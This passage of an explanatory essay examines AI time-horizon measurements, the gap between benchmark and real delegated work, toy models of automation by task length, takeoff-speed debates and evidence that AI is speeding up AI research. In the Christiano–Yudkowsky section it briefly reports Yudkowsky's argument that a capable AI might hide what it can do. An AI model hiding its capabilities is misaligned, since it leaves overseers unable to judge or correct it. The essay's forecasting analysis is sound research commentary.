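| Research tasks at OpenAI, without intervention | about 50 minutes | OpenAI's agents, March 2026 |
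| Mathematics problems, without written reasoning | 3.5 minutes | Claude Opus 4.5 |

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, finds no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end. It concludes that some components of the research are becoming automated but that people remain involved. The report assesses the whole research process, whereas OpenAI's figures are success rates for tasks of a given length. A company could have a high success rate on the tasks it delegates to AI and still have people involved in most of its research if it delegates few tasks completely.

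### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses the data from OpenAI and Google to dispute forecasts, based on METR's trend, that AI will soon do tasks that take people years. Such forecasts appear in extrapolations of METR's chart and in *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. If horizons are far longer on benchmarks than in real work, a forecast based on benchmarks starts from an overestimate of what AI can do in practice. Naam doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no field data when they built their models. But he argues that tests a program can score select for clear-cut tasks and leave out the messiness of real ones.

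To compare the two, Naam needed a benchmark horizon for the newest models, which METR's January 2026 suite could no longer measure reliably. He used estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that pools many benchmarks. Older models have both an ECI score and a measured horizon, and the relationship between the two can be used to convert a newer model's score into a horizon. At 80% success, with each company's figure matched to the same model, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's field horizon and 41 times Google's. For *AI 2027*, the ratios were 111 and 114.

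Naam also estimated that the best models anywhere had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's field horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies field horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. He found that OpenAI's field horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* predicted, and concluded that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening.

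Naam's 26.7 hours is the weakest number in the comparison because nobody measured it. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, so his figure implies a 50% horizon of roughly three to four working weeks. METR's November tests put recent public models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about one working week. By the same ratio, their 80% horizon would be seven to ten hours, which is 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. This range is also inexact, because the November suite relies on estimated human times, but it supports a ratio of 30 or more at 80% success and casts doubt on a ratio of 133.

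Another part of the difference between 33 and 133 probably comes from comparing different laboratories, since the larger figure compares the best model from any company with the agents used inside OpenAI. Naam considers the objection that Anthropic may simply be far ahead, and complains that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. Its published figures suggest rapid growth. The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings. The share of all work that Claude leads under supervision can't be compared with a success rate on tasks delegated without supervision, so nobody can yet say whether Anthropic's field horizon is longer than OpenAI's.

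A subtler objection is that some of the tasks researchers delegate must be impossible, because the idea doesn't work, the agent lacks access to a file, or the instructions contradict each other. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite. If 15% of the tasks given to the imaginary system from earlier were impossible, it would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would fall by about four-fifths, from 3.4 hours to 42 minutes, while its 50% horizon would fall by only about a third, from 17 hours to about 11. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, the system would have no 80% horizon, however good it became at the rest.

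This could explain much of the gap and why it appears to grow. As agents improve, impossible tasks make up a growing share of their failures, so the 80% horizon stalls despite the improvement. The field data roughly fit this pattern, since the 50% horizon more than doubled between March and October while the 80% horizon barely moved. But agents that make careless mistakes on easy work would produce similar data. To tell the two explanations apart, OpenAI would have to check how many of the failed tasks a skilled person could have finished. Real work also includes impossible tasks, so a forecast of what AI will do in an office has to allow for them.

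Changes in what people delegate also make the growth rate hard to interpret. OpenAI's mix of tasks shifted during 2026, and The Rundown AI notes that some of the improvement could come from better choices about what to delegate. Suppose an organisation delegates only the two kinds of work that EconoTimes describes, and agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of the others. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to two fifths, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 47% without any agent getting better. The success rate could also understate the agents' progress, because people who trust an agent more may explain less and hand over harder problems. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were giving agents higher-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, since two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

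In March, Redwood Research had estimated a much smaller gap. It thought horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and it saw no sign that this factor was growing quickly. That would have given a model like Opus 4.6 a field horizon of four to six hours, while OpenAI's data for March suggest about 50 minutes at the same 50% success rate. The larger gap deserves more weight because OpenAI's figure comes from records of actual use, while Redwood Research offered its own as an impression. However, the gap has not clearly widened at this success rate. The ratio of METR's horizon to OpenAI's was about 14 in March (using Opus 4.6, another company's model) and 18 in October (using GPT-6 Astra), a change too small to mean much given the errors in all four numbers.

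Some of the disagreement is also over what counts as the AI's own work. OpenAI's 13% success rate for tasks of four to eight hours in March leaves out every task in which a researcher stepped in. Such tasks made up more than half of the successes of that length in the surrounding months, so including them would roughly double the rate. A new employee who asks a colleague two questions during an afternoon's work has still done the work, and an agent that needs two corrections may have saved its user most of the afternoon. Researchers can't use METR's tasks to decide how much help to allow, because none involves a conversation with a person.

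## Why the effects arrive late and then quickly

Most people judge AI by whether their own work has changed, so a technology can improve steadily for years and seem to them not to be improving. Very little paid work consists of tasks that take a second or a minute, so a system that can do only those tasks takes over very little of it. Far more consists of tasks that take hours or days, and once a system's horizon reaches that range, each doubling of that horizon adds a lot of work that it can do.

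### A toy model of work by task length

An illustration with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose working hours follow a log-normal distribution over task lengths, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The median is four hours and one standard deviation is a factor of eight, so about two thirds of all working hours go to tasks of between half an hour and 32 hours. A task counts as within reach if it is no longer than the system's time horizon. With a horizon of h hours, the share of working hours within reach is

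share = Φ(log₂(h/4) / 3)

Here Φ gives the fraction of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. We divide by 3 because a factor of eight is three doublings.

| Time horizon | Share of working hours within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.0002% |
| 1 minute | 0.4% |
| 15 minutes | 9% |
| 1 hour | 25% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 75% |
| 64 hours | 91% |

Going from one second to one minute takes about six doublings, and the share stays under 1% throughout. The six doublings from one hour to 64 hours raise it from 25% to 91%. These two increases in task length are the same height on METR's chart. At the latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling, the eight doublings from 15 minutes to 64 hours, which raise the share from 9% to 91%, would take 29 months.

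Short tasks matter so little because they take up little working time, even though there are many of them. In this model, half of all tasks take about three minutes or less, but together they fill only 2% of working hours. A system could therefore beat people at most of the tasks they do in a day and still save them almost no time.

The toy model gives the same contrast when it uses measured horizons. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, METR's horizon doubled about seven times, and the share of paid work AI could do in the model rose from nearly zero to about 2%. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled between seven and eight times, and the share rose to 70%. That is not a realistic estimate for February 2026, because METR's horizons apply to tidy software tasks, and even on those they mark the length at which AI has a 50% chance of success. OpenAI's October data imply a field horizon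 of about 2.2 hours, which gives a share of 39%, and even that figure is based on staff at an AI company who work largely with code.

The median of four hours is a guess. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers about thousands of job tasks from a US government list, and most took between one and ten hours. That makes four hours plausible, but the survey counts tasks rather than hours and covers only work with a substantial written part. If the median were 40 hours, everything in the table would happen 3.3 doublings, or 12 months, later.

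The number of very long tasks is also uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines METR's trend with a distribution of task lengths for AI research. It assumes a Pareto tail, which contains more very long tasks than a log-normal one. Under that assumption, each doubling of the horizon lets AI automate the same fraction of the remaining work, so the last part takes much longer to automate. The slow start is less sensitive to such assumptions. *Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation* (2025) ranks tasks by complexity instead of length and gets the same pattern, with automation slow until about 2030 and rapid in the mid-2030s. Those dates follow from assumed speeds, so they aren't independent evidence about timing.

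### How sharp the change is for one kind of work

The toy model assumes that AI always succeeds at tasks shorter than its horizon and always fails at longer ones. In METR's success curve, the chance of success instead falls gradually as tasks get longer. Using that curve with β = 0.6, as in the earlier example, the expected share of work AI completes successfully rises from 17% to 83% over the same eight doublings. The change is more gradual, but most of it still happens within those 29 months.

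Mertens and colleagues found a much flatter curve. They asked people with experience of the relevant job to rate written work by 41 language models, and collected more than 60,000 ratings. A response counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits. Making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate from 60% to about 53%. On METR's curve, with β = 0.6, the same change would lower it from 60% to 17%.

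With a curve this flat, horizons can grow quickly while the work changes slowly. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate of the best models on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to 70%. That is equivalent to task length doubling every 2.7 months, faster than METR's latest figure, but the failure rate, which is what an office worker would notice, halves only every two to three years. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a rising tide, in contrast to a wave that crashes over one set of tasks at a time, and they think it gives workers and governments more warning.

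Their result probably holds for drafting text better than for work in general. They used GPT-4 to select tasks where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. Raters also judge a report without trying to act on it, whereas a program has to run. Long software tasks are hard because later steps depend on earlier ones, and a four-hour report may involve few such steps. Even within the survey, the slope varied across job families, and in about half of them task length made no detectable difference.

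### Christiano and Yudkowsky on smoothness

In 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who have long written about the dangers of advanced AI, argued about whether it would arrive gradually. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the dispute. Christiano had made a testable prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years. If Christiano is right, people will see the world changing dramatically before it is transformed.

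His reason was that useful inventions nearly always have slightly worse predecessors, and slightly worse versions of a very useful thing are still useful. Companies will also be trying hard to make AI useful, so they are unlikely to overlook a huge improvement.

Yudkowsky replied that progress can look smooth afterwards, once somebody has found the right quantity to plot, and still be abrupt by the measures people cared about at the time. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper about improvement on some benchmark in the year the AI goes from 5 to 15, but society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

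The writer Gwern made a similar point about a real system, GPT-3, which roughly continued an existing trend in how well language models predict text. Nobody could tell from that trend which score would separate a toy from a useful tool. Christiano answered that Yudkowsky could choose a measure he did care about, such as jobs done or money earned, and Christiano would predict gradual change in that too. Yudkowsky didn't expect money to give much warning. He argued that regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the cars work, and that a sufficiently capable AI might hide what it can do.

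The toy model partly supports both Yudkowsky and Christiano. It contains no jump, yet more than four fifths of the work comes within reach in under two and a half years, after a long period in which almost none did, which is Yudkowsky's point about graphs. But the share of work within reach also passes through every value on the way up. Going from 1% to 50% takes 25 months at 3.6 months per doubling, and about four years at the seven months of METR's 2025 paper. Somebody who watched this share would have a warning, as Christiano expects, though it might be short.

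Yudkowsky also thought general intelligence might be like a nuclear bomb, which either works or doesn't, a possibility that no smooth model can capture. His main example was the step from chimpanzees to humans. It multiplied the number of neurons by about four, as the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees had, but only the later step led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology, so a small change could greatly improve an ability that evolution had neglected. He expected AI developers to neglect fewer such abilities, because they select for usefulness all the time.

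METR's record since 2019 supports Christiano on this point, at least for software, because the horizon has climbed without any single leap much larger than the rest. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who expected steady trends to continue until the break. That is why the two struggled to find predictions they disagreed on.

### Two ways to extrapolate

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that forecasters who start from visible effects make another mistake. One way to forecast is to extrapolate from what AI does now and how fast it is improving. The other is to judge how hard each task is from what the human brain needs to do it, how much training data exists and how expensive it is to score attempts. Erdil thinks the first works better for tasks that AI already does passably, and the second for tasks it can't do at all.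 He expects most of the future economic gains to come from tasks AI can't yet do, so he thinks forecasts extrapolated from its current abilities will be far too low.

He gives examples of how the first approach has failed. In an influential 2013 paper on the automation of jobs, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could take over only work for which a programmer can write out the rules. Systems that learn from examples then made that assumption outdated. Later in the decade, a popular book described AI as a technology for cheap prediction, shortly before AI began to write and draw. The table of what AI could do in Ng's 2016 article, the source of the one-second rule, omits programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and image generation.

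Erdil mainly criticizes an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. The calculation starts with the roughly 20% of US work, measured by wages, that is exposed to language models. Automation would pay for itself on 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. On those tasks labour costs fall by 30%, and labour is half of all costs, so total costs fall by 15%. That raises productivity on those tasks by 17.6%, which over 4.6% of work comes to about 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure.

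Erdil calls this a reasonable estimate for a technology that only gets better at the same tasks. But the estimate keeps the list of tasks fixed for ten years. In the toy model, a forecaster who fixed the list when the horizon was 15 minutes would count tasks that make up 9% of working hours. After the horizon had doubled eight more times, those tasks would be a tenth of the work AI could do.

Erdil's own alternative is much less precise than Acemoglu's arithmetic. He treats the brain as proof that about 10²⁴ calculations of training are enough for human-level ability, given a good enough learning algorithm. AI companies already train on that scale but lack the algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ calculations. Erdil estimates that developers have used 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ so far, and he spreads his uncertainty evenly over every power of ten between that and evolution's limit. If developers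 use a thousand times more by 2030, they will cover three of the 15 or more powers of ten that remain, which gives about a 20% chance of success. He halves this in case the model is wrong, then adds that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. The result is a reason to take early dates seriously, but it isn't a reliable probability because it depends so heavily on an even spread over such a wide range.

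Measuring tasks by length partly avoids Erdil's choice, because it puts tasks that AI can't yet do on the same scale as those it can. In early 2025 no system could do a week-long software task, but forecasters could already extend METR's trend line to predict when one would. They couldn't use the trend line this way for tasks that differed in something other than length.

### From more code to more software

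Erdil writes mainly about what AI will be able to do. Employers see an effect only when people use that ability and the rest of the work keeps up. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's impact on labour, distinguishes what AI can do from its effects on work, and notes that time savings on single tasks appear quickly, while reorganising companies and retraining workers take much longer.

Software is the best place to see this, since AI is strongest there and programmers' work leaves detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who began using AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work while the developer watches, and agents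 that work alone. With all three, activity rose by these amounts:

| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

A 180% rise in commits thus led to a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has grown in three of them and hardly at all in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any. Either the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet. These figures could miss some gains, because a release with twice as many features still counts as one release, and the data exclude software that companies build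 for themselves.

Their explanation is that each stage combines what the previous stage produced with effort of its own, and the two are poor substitutes. More code is of little use without more people to review it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.25, where zero would mean that output needs the two in fixed proportions. If code production becomes unlimited and the effort at the next stage stays the same, output there rises only by a factor of

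(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

where θ is the percentage by which output rises when the amount of code rises by 1%. With σ = 0.25 the exponent is −1/3. If θ is 0.5, unlimited code raises output by 26%. If θ is 0.9, output slightly more than doubles.

These limits assume that people stay where they are. Tadepalli models AI research, where tasks are also poor substitutes for each other, but lets the researchers move to whatever AI can't do. If AI does a share α of the tasks in unlimited amounts, the ceiling on output is higher by a factor of

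(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

With the same σ of 0.25 and AI doing 90% of the tasks, output could rise about 21-fold if everybody moves to the remaining tenth of the work. The first formula, with θ at 0.9, gives a factor of about two. The tenfold difference comes entirely from that move, which takes new roles, new skills and time. An organisation's gain may therefore stay small long after AI can do most of a job, then grow much larger as the organisation reorganises.

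At one company the gain from AI came slowly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief ordered a doubling of merged pull requests per engineer in June 2025. The firm put no limit on its developers' use of AI tools, but output approached the target only in April 2026. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they gained experience. Three major new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, came out during the study, and the paper found no clear extra gain for AI users after any of them. An observer at the firm could not have told from the number of pull requests when AI had improved.

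Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which suggests that quality held up. The gain was concentrated in newer code and barely appeared in older projects. He and colleagues consider the firm an unusually favourable setting for AI, so other companies may take longer. They didn't measure whether customers got twice as much useful software, and Demirer and colleagues' results give reason to doubt it.

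### When a job pays off only if every piece is done

The toy model so far counts each task separately, but a customer may want only the finished product. Suppose every job has ten pieces, and each piece independently has the chance of being within the AI's reach shown in the first table. The AI can finish a job alone only if all ten pieces are within reach, so the share of jobs it can finish alone is the share in the first table raised to the tenth power. The last column of the next table instead assumes that people do the pieces the AI can't, and that the AI's work is free and needs no checking.

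| Time horizon | Work within reach | Ten-piece jobs AI can finish alone | Output per person if people do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9% | almost none | 1.1 times |
| 1 hour | 25% | almost none | 1.3 times |
| 4 hours | 50% | 0.1% | 2 times |
| 16 hours | 75% | 5% | 4 times |
| 64 hours | 91% | 38% | 11 times |
| 256 hours | 98% | 79% | 44 times |

Complete jobs come within reach later than separate tasks, but then more quickly, because the AI has to be able to do every piece. When half of all work is within reach, the AI can finish one job in a thousand. The share of complete jobs doesn't reach 10% until the horizon is about 22 hours, whereas the share of separate tasks passes 10% at 17 minutes. The share of complete jobs then rises from 10% to 90% in four and a half doublings of the horizon, or 16 months, compared with 28 months for separate tasks. Real jobs would fall somewhere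 between the two, because the pieces of one job tend to resemble each other and so are more likely to come within reach together.

If people do the parts of each job that AI can't, the benefits start earlier, but most still come late. Lengthening the horizon from 64 hours to 256 adds only seven percentage points to the share of work AI can do, but it quadruples output per person because the human part of each job shrinks from 9% to about 2%. Someone tracking the share of tasks AI can do would see progress level off just as its effects became largest.

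Human review can cancel much of this gain. Suppose a person has to review everything the AI does, and reviewing takes a fifth as long as doing the work. Output per person at a 64-hour horizon is then 3.7 times the original level instead of 11, and no horizon can raise it above five times. To get past that limit, the firm that He and colleagues studied would have to replace human reviewers with automated ones, and trust them to catch what its overloaded staff no longer have time to look for.

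## Extrapolating the trend: steady, speeding up or slowing

How soon the late gains arrive depends on how fast the time horizon keeps doubling. Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about this in the 2023 discussion under *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. Kokotajlo asked when an AI agent would be able to pursue goals on the internet for several days as coherently as a typical professional. In what he called a "very haphazard" answer, Ngo put the systems of the time at one second, counted a day as roughly 10,000 seconds, and guessed that the time horizon would grow tenfold every 1.5 years. At that rate, it would double every 5.4 months and reach several days in six to seven years, in 2029 or 2030. Ngo said more careful study could persuade him to halve or double the 1.5 years.

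Kokotajlo expected the rate of progress to rise. In his median projection, AI would be able to do nearly all intellectual tasks of up to 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) in 2026. Such systems would automate large parts of AI research, so 10,000-second tasks would follow in less than a year, and research would then speed up further. His chart of the two forecasts gave 25 seconds and 100 seconds for 2025. No test for t-AGI exists, so nobody could have told these apart. He regretted that the forecasts would not diverge strongly "until it's pretty much too late".

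The two would also use the same measurements differently. According to Kokotajlo, Ngo would measure the growth rate and assume it would continue for years. Kokotajlo would use the rate to guess how long was left before progress "goes critical", and would watch for signs that automation was speeding up AI research.

### Why early data can't separate the curves

METR's November 2026 tests put the best public models at about a working week, or 40 hours. Reaching a working year, or 2,000 hours, would take another 5.6 doublings, since it is 50 times as long. That would take 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or 40 months at seven.

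If the first doubling takes D months and each one after it is shorter by a fraction r, the time needed for n doublings is

D · (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) / r

With D = 3.6 and r = 0.1, the horizon reaches a working year after 16 months. The doublings take 3.6 months, 3.24 months, 2.92 months and so on. Infinitely many of them add up to 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after three years.

The next table compares this curve with steady growth and with slowing growth, in which each doubling takes 10% longer than the last. All three start at 40 hours, and their first doubling takes 3.6 months.

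| Months from the start | Each doubling 10% longer | Steady | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 123 hours | 127 hours | 133 hours |
| 12 | 324 hours | 403 hours | 576 hours |
| 24 | 1,640 hours | 4,060 hours | 55,000 hours |
| 36 | 6,200 hours | 41,000 hours | infinite |

After six months, the three forecasts differ by less than 10%. After a year, the highest is less than twice the lowest, whereas the top of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 times the bottom. By the time the forecasts differ enough to measure, the fastest has already passed tasks that take a person a working year.

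The date when the horizon becomes infinite also depends heavily on how much faster each doubling is than the last, which nobody can measure well. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the horizon reaches a working year after 18 months and becomes infinite after six years. If each takes 15% less time, the horizon reaches a working year after 14 months and becomes infinite after two years. A forecaster could be nearly right about the next year and a half and still be wrong by four years about when the horizon becomes infinite.

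Nor does the record since 2019 settle the matter. Growth was clearly faster after 2024 than before, but this could be a curve that bends all the time or a straight line that became steeper once. Both of the following start from GPT-2's two seconds:

| Model | Measured horizon | Each doubling 6% shorter than the last | Seven months per doubling to the end of 2023, then four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 3.4 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
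| o3 | 2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 7 hours | 14 hours |

Both the straight line and the bending curve fit the data well, given the measurement errors. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the straight line reaches a working year in 23 months. The bending curve gets there in 17 months and becomes infinite in about five years, which the straight line never does.

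All these dates assume that task difficulty keeps rising evenly with task length, even at lengths for which METR has almost no human timings. They also apply to tasks that a program can score. If Naam is right that a forecast should start from real delegated work, the starting point would be the 50% field horizon of 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's October figures. That is nearly ten doublings short of a working year, which would take about four years at the five months per doubling that those figures suggest.

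### What an infinite horizon would mean

If a system had an infinite horizon, its success rate would never fall to 50%, however long the tasks were. It might still fail at many tasks because it lacked an idea or misjudged what the customer wanted, but it would no longer fail because the work went on for too long.

A system can lengthen its horizon by repairing more of its own mistakes. Suppose it makes an average of one potentially fatal mistake per hour of human work and repairs 85% of them. With a constant hazard rate, its 50% horizon is 4.6 hours. Repairing 90% gives 6.9 hours, 95% gives 14 hours, and 100% gives an infinite horizon. If the repair rate rises by five percentage points with each new model, the horizon grows by a larger factor each time. If each new model instead halves the share of mistakes left unrepaired, the horizon doubles each time and stays finite. The second pattern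 seems more natural for a skill that nobody performs perfectly, but the two could look alike for several years.

The nature of the tasks could also make the trend speed up. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argued in March 2026 that very few tasks inherently take a year. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people because each action depends on everything before it, but a month-long project is fairly easy to divide, and companies nearly always split projects of several years into smaller pieces. If this is true in an extreme form, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the pieces.

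Cotra thought splitting a large project into smaller tasks probably wouldn't fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months. Even so, an AI would then need only a two-month horizon to handle the project, and at the current rate AIs would reach that in about 11 months.

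To predict a particular event from METR's trend, forecasters need to know what time horizon AI must reach for it to happen. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wanted to predict when a leading company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says it is unclear which horizon this requires, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It also says that people strongly disagree about how superexponential the trend should be, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions.

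Kokotajlo had already lowered his estimate of the required horizon, at 80% success, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). At four months per doubling, his estimate at the time, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

### Reasons to expect faster growth

In his exchange with Ngo, Kokotajlo argued that skill at short tasks carries over to long ones. Once systems are very good at everything people can do in half an hour, a little more training and scaling should soon let them do much longer tasks. A person who has learned to keep good notes, check results and abandon a bad plan during a day's work needs few new skills to do the same for a week. If AI is similar, each doubling of task length should require less new learning than the one before.

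METR's data only weakly support this idea. It would fit well with an agent whose risk of failure falls as a task goes on. METR's results appear to show such a fall, but it could come from differences between tasks.

His other reason was that AI would speed up AI research. If each doubling of the horizon still takes the same amount of research but the research takes less time, the horizon doubles faster, even if long tasks have no special property. But the doubling time keeps shrinking only if each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to make up for the next improvement being harder to find.

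### Reasons to expect slower growth

*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post written after METR's January 2026 revision, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, mainly because companies would run out of room to shift training computation to reinforcement learning. A company that uses only 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold without adding chips. Once the share reaches half, the amount can at most double, and after that it can grow only as fast as total training computation. The post also mentions Toby Ord's view that much of the recent gain came from letting models use more computation while they answer, which has limits of its own.

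Total computing power can't keep growing at its current rate for long either. According to the post, continuing to scale up after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If AI hasn't reached human level by then, companies may have to rely on many years of smaller gains in efficiency.

Such a slowdown would not undo the gains already made. By the post's calculation, two years of doubling every 3.5 months leaves models with horizons about ten times as long as doubling every seven months would have. The post still forecast AGI fairly soon, with a median of three years.

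METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown so far at 50% success. The trend at 80% success is less clear. One reader of the post noticed that the 80% horizon had risen quickly up to o3 and then returned to roughly its earlier growth rate, and another found that Opus 4.6 also fit the slower trend. Early in 2026, a forecaster could therefore have concluded that growth was accelerating or that it had already slowed, depending on which success rate they used.

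An older argument for slow growth is that training on long tasks takes more computation. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of AI timelines included a "horizon length", which is different from METR's time horizon. It is roughly how much activity an AI must complete before it's possible to tell whether a change made it better or worse. Cotra's model multiplies the computation needed for training by this length, so the same number of rounds of feedback takes 28,800 times as much computation if each comes after an eight-hour working day (28,800 seconds) instead of after one second.

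Kokotajlo said this was a central disagreement between him and Cotra. He thought she and others put the computation needed to train human-level AI with the methods of 2020 at around 10³⁶ calculations, while he put it at about 10²⁹. If the whole difference came from the horizon length, it would be the difference between getting feedback every second and getting it after ten million seconds, or 1.4 working years.

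Recent growth in time horizons counts against the stricter version of Cotra's assumption. The LessWrong post cites an estimate that training computation historically grew three- to fourfold a year, about the same rate as time horizons. Since 2024, horizons have grown about tenfold a year, but the growth of computation has not sped up to match. The resources needed for practice may still matter for much longer tasks, though. An AI that works ten times as fast as a person would need more than eight days for one attempt at a year-long task, and companies would need many attempts.

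### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR investigated this question at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people there for 11 weeks. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

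METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

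Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The speed-up does not by itself show that AI caused it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the speed-up. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

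Outsiders can't check this guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", with the stated aim of not helping its competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

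Anthropic's public and unreleased models together are hard to read as a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its successors) that the public models alone could be read that way.

METR's time horizons, which also come mostly from public models, don't show the same acceleration. In the period that METR used as its baseline for Anthropic, horizons were already doubling every three to four months. At twice that pace, they would double in less than two months, but METR's November tests gave a doubling time of 3.6 months. The delay before release and the inclusion of other companies may each explain part of the difference. The two scales may also behave differently, since equal gains on an index don't necessarily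 multiply the horizon by equal factors.

### Cotra's reading

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called the report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted material. Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for dramatic acceleration at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

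She also argued that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than two. Progress comes from more training computation as well as from better methods. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, the methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally, so that

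rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × computation for experiments)

If the amount of computation stays fixed, improving methods twice as fast takes four times the labour, and three times as fast takes nine times. She raised the estimate to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. That is equivalent to every researcher at Anthropic doing ten days' work each day. Anthropic's employees informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

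The estimate of ten depends heavily on assuming equal importance. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, speeding up methods two- to threefold would take 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour. With an exponent of 0.3, it would take 10 to 39 times as much. The employees' figure seems to support Cotra's, but people may overestimate how much a tool helps them, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

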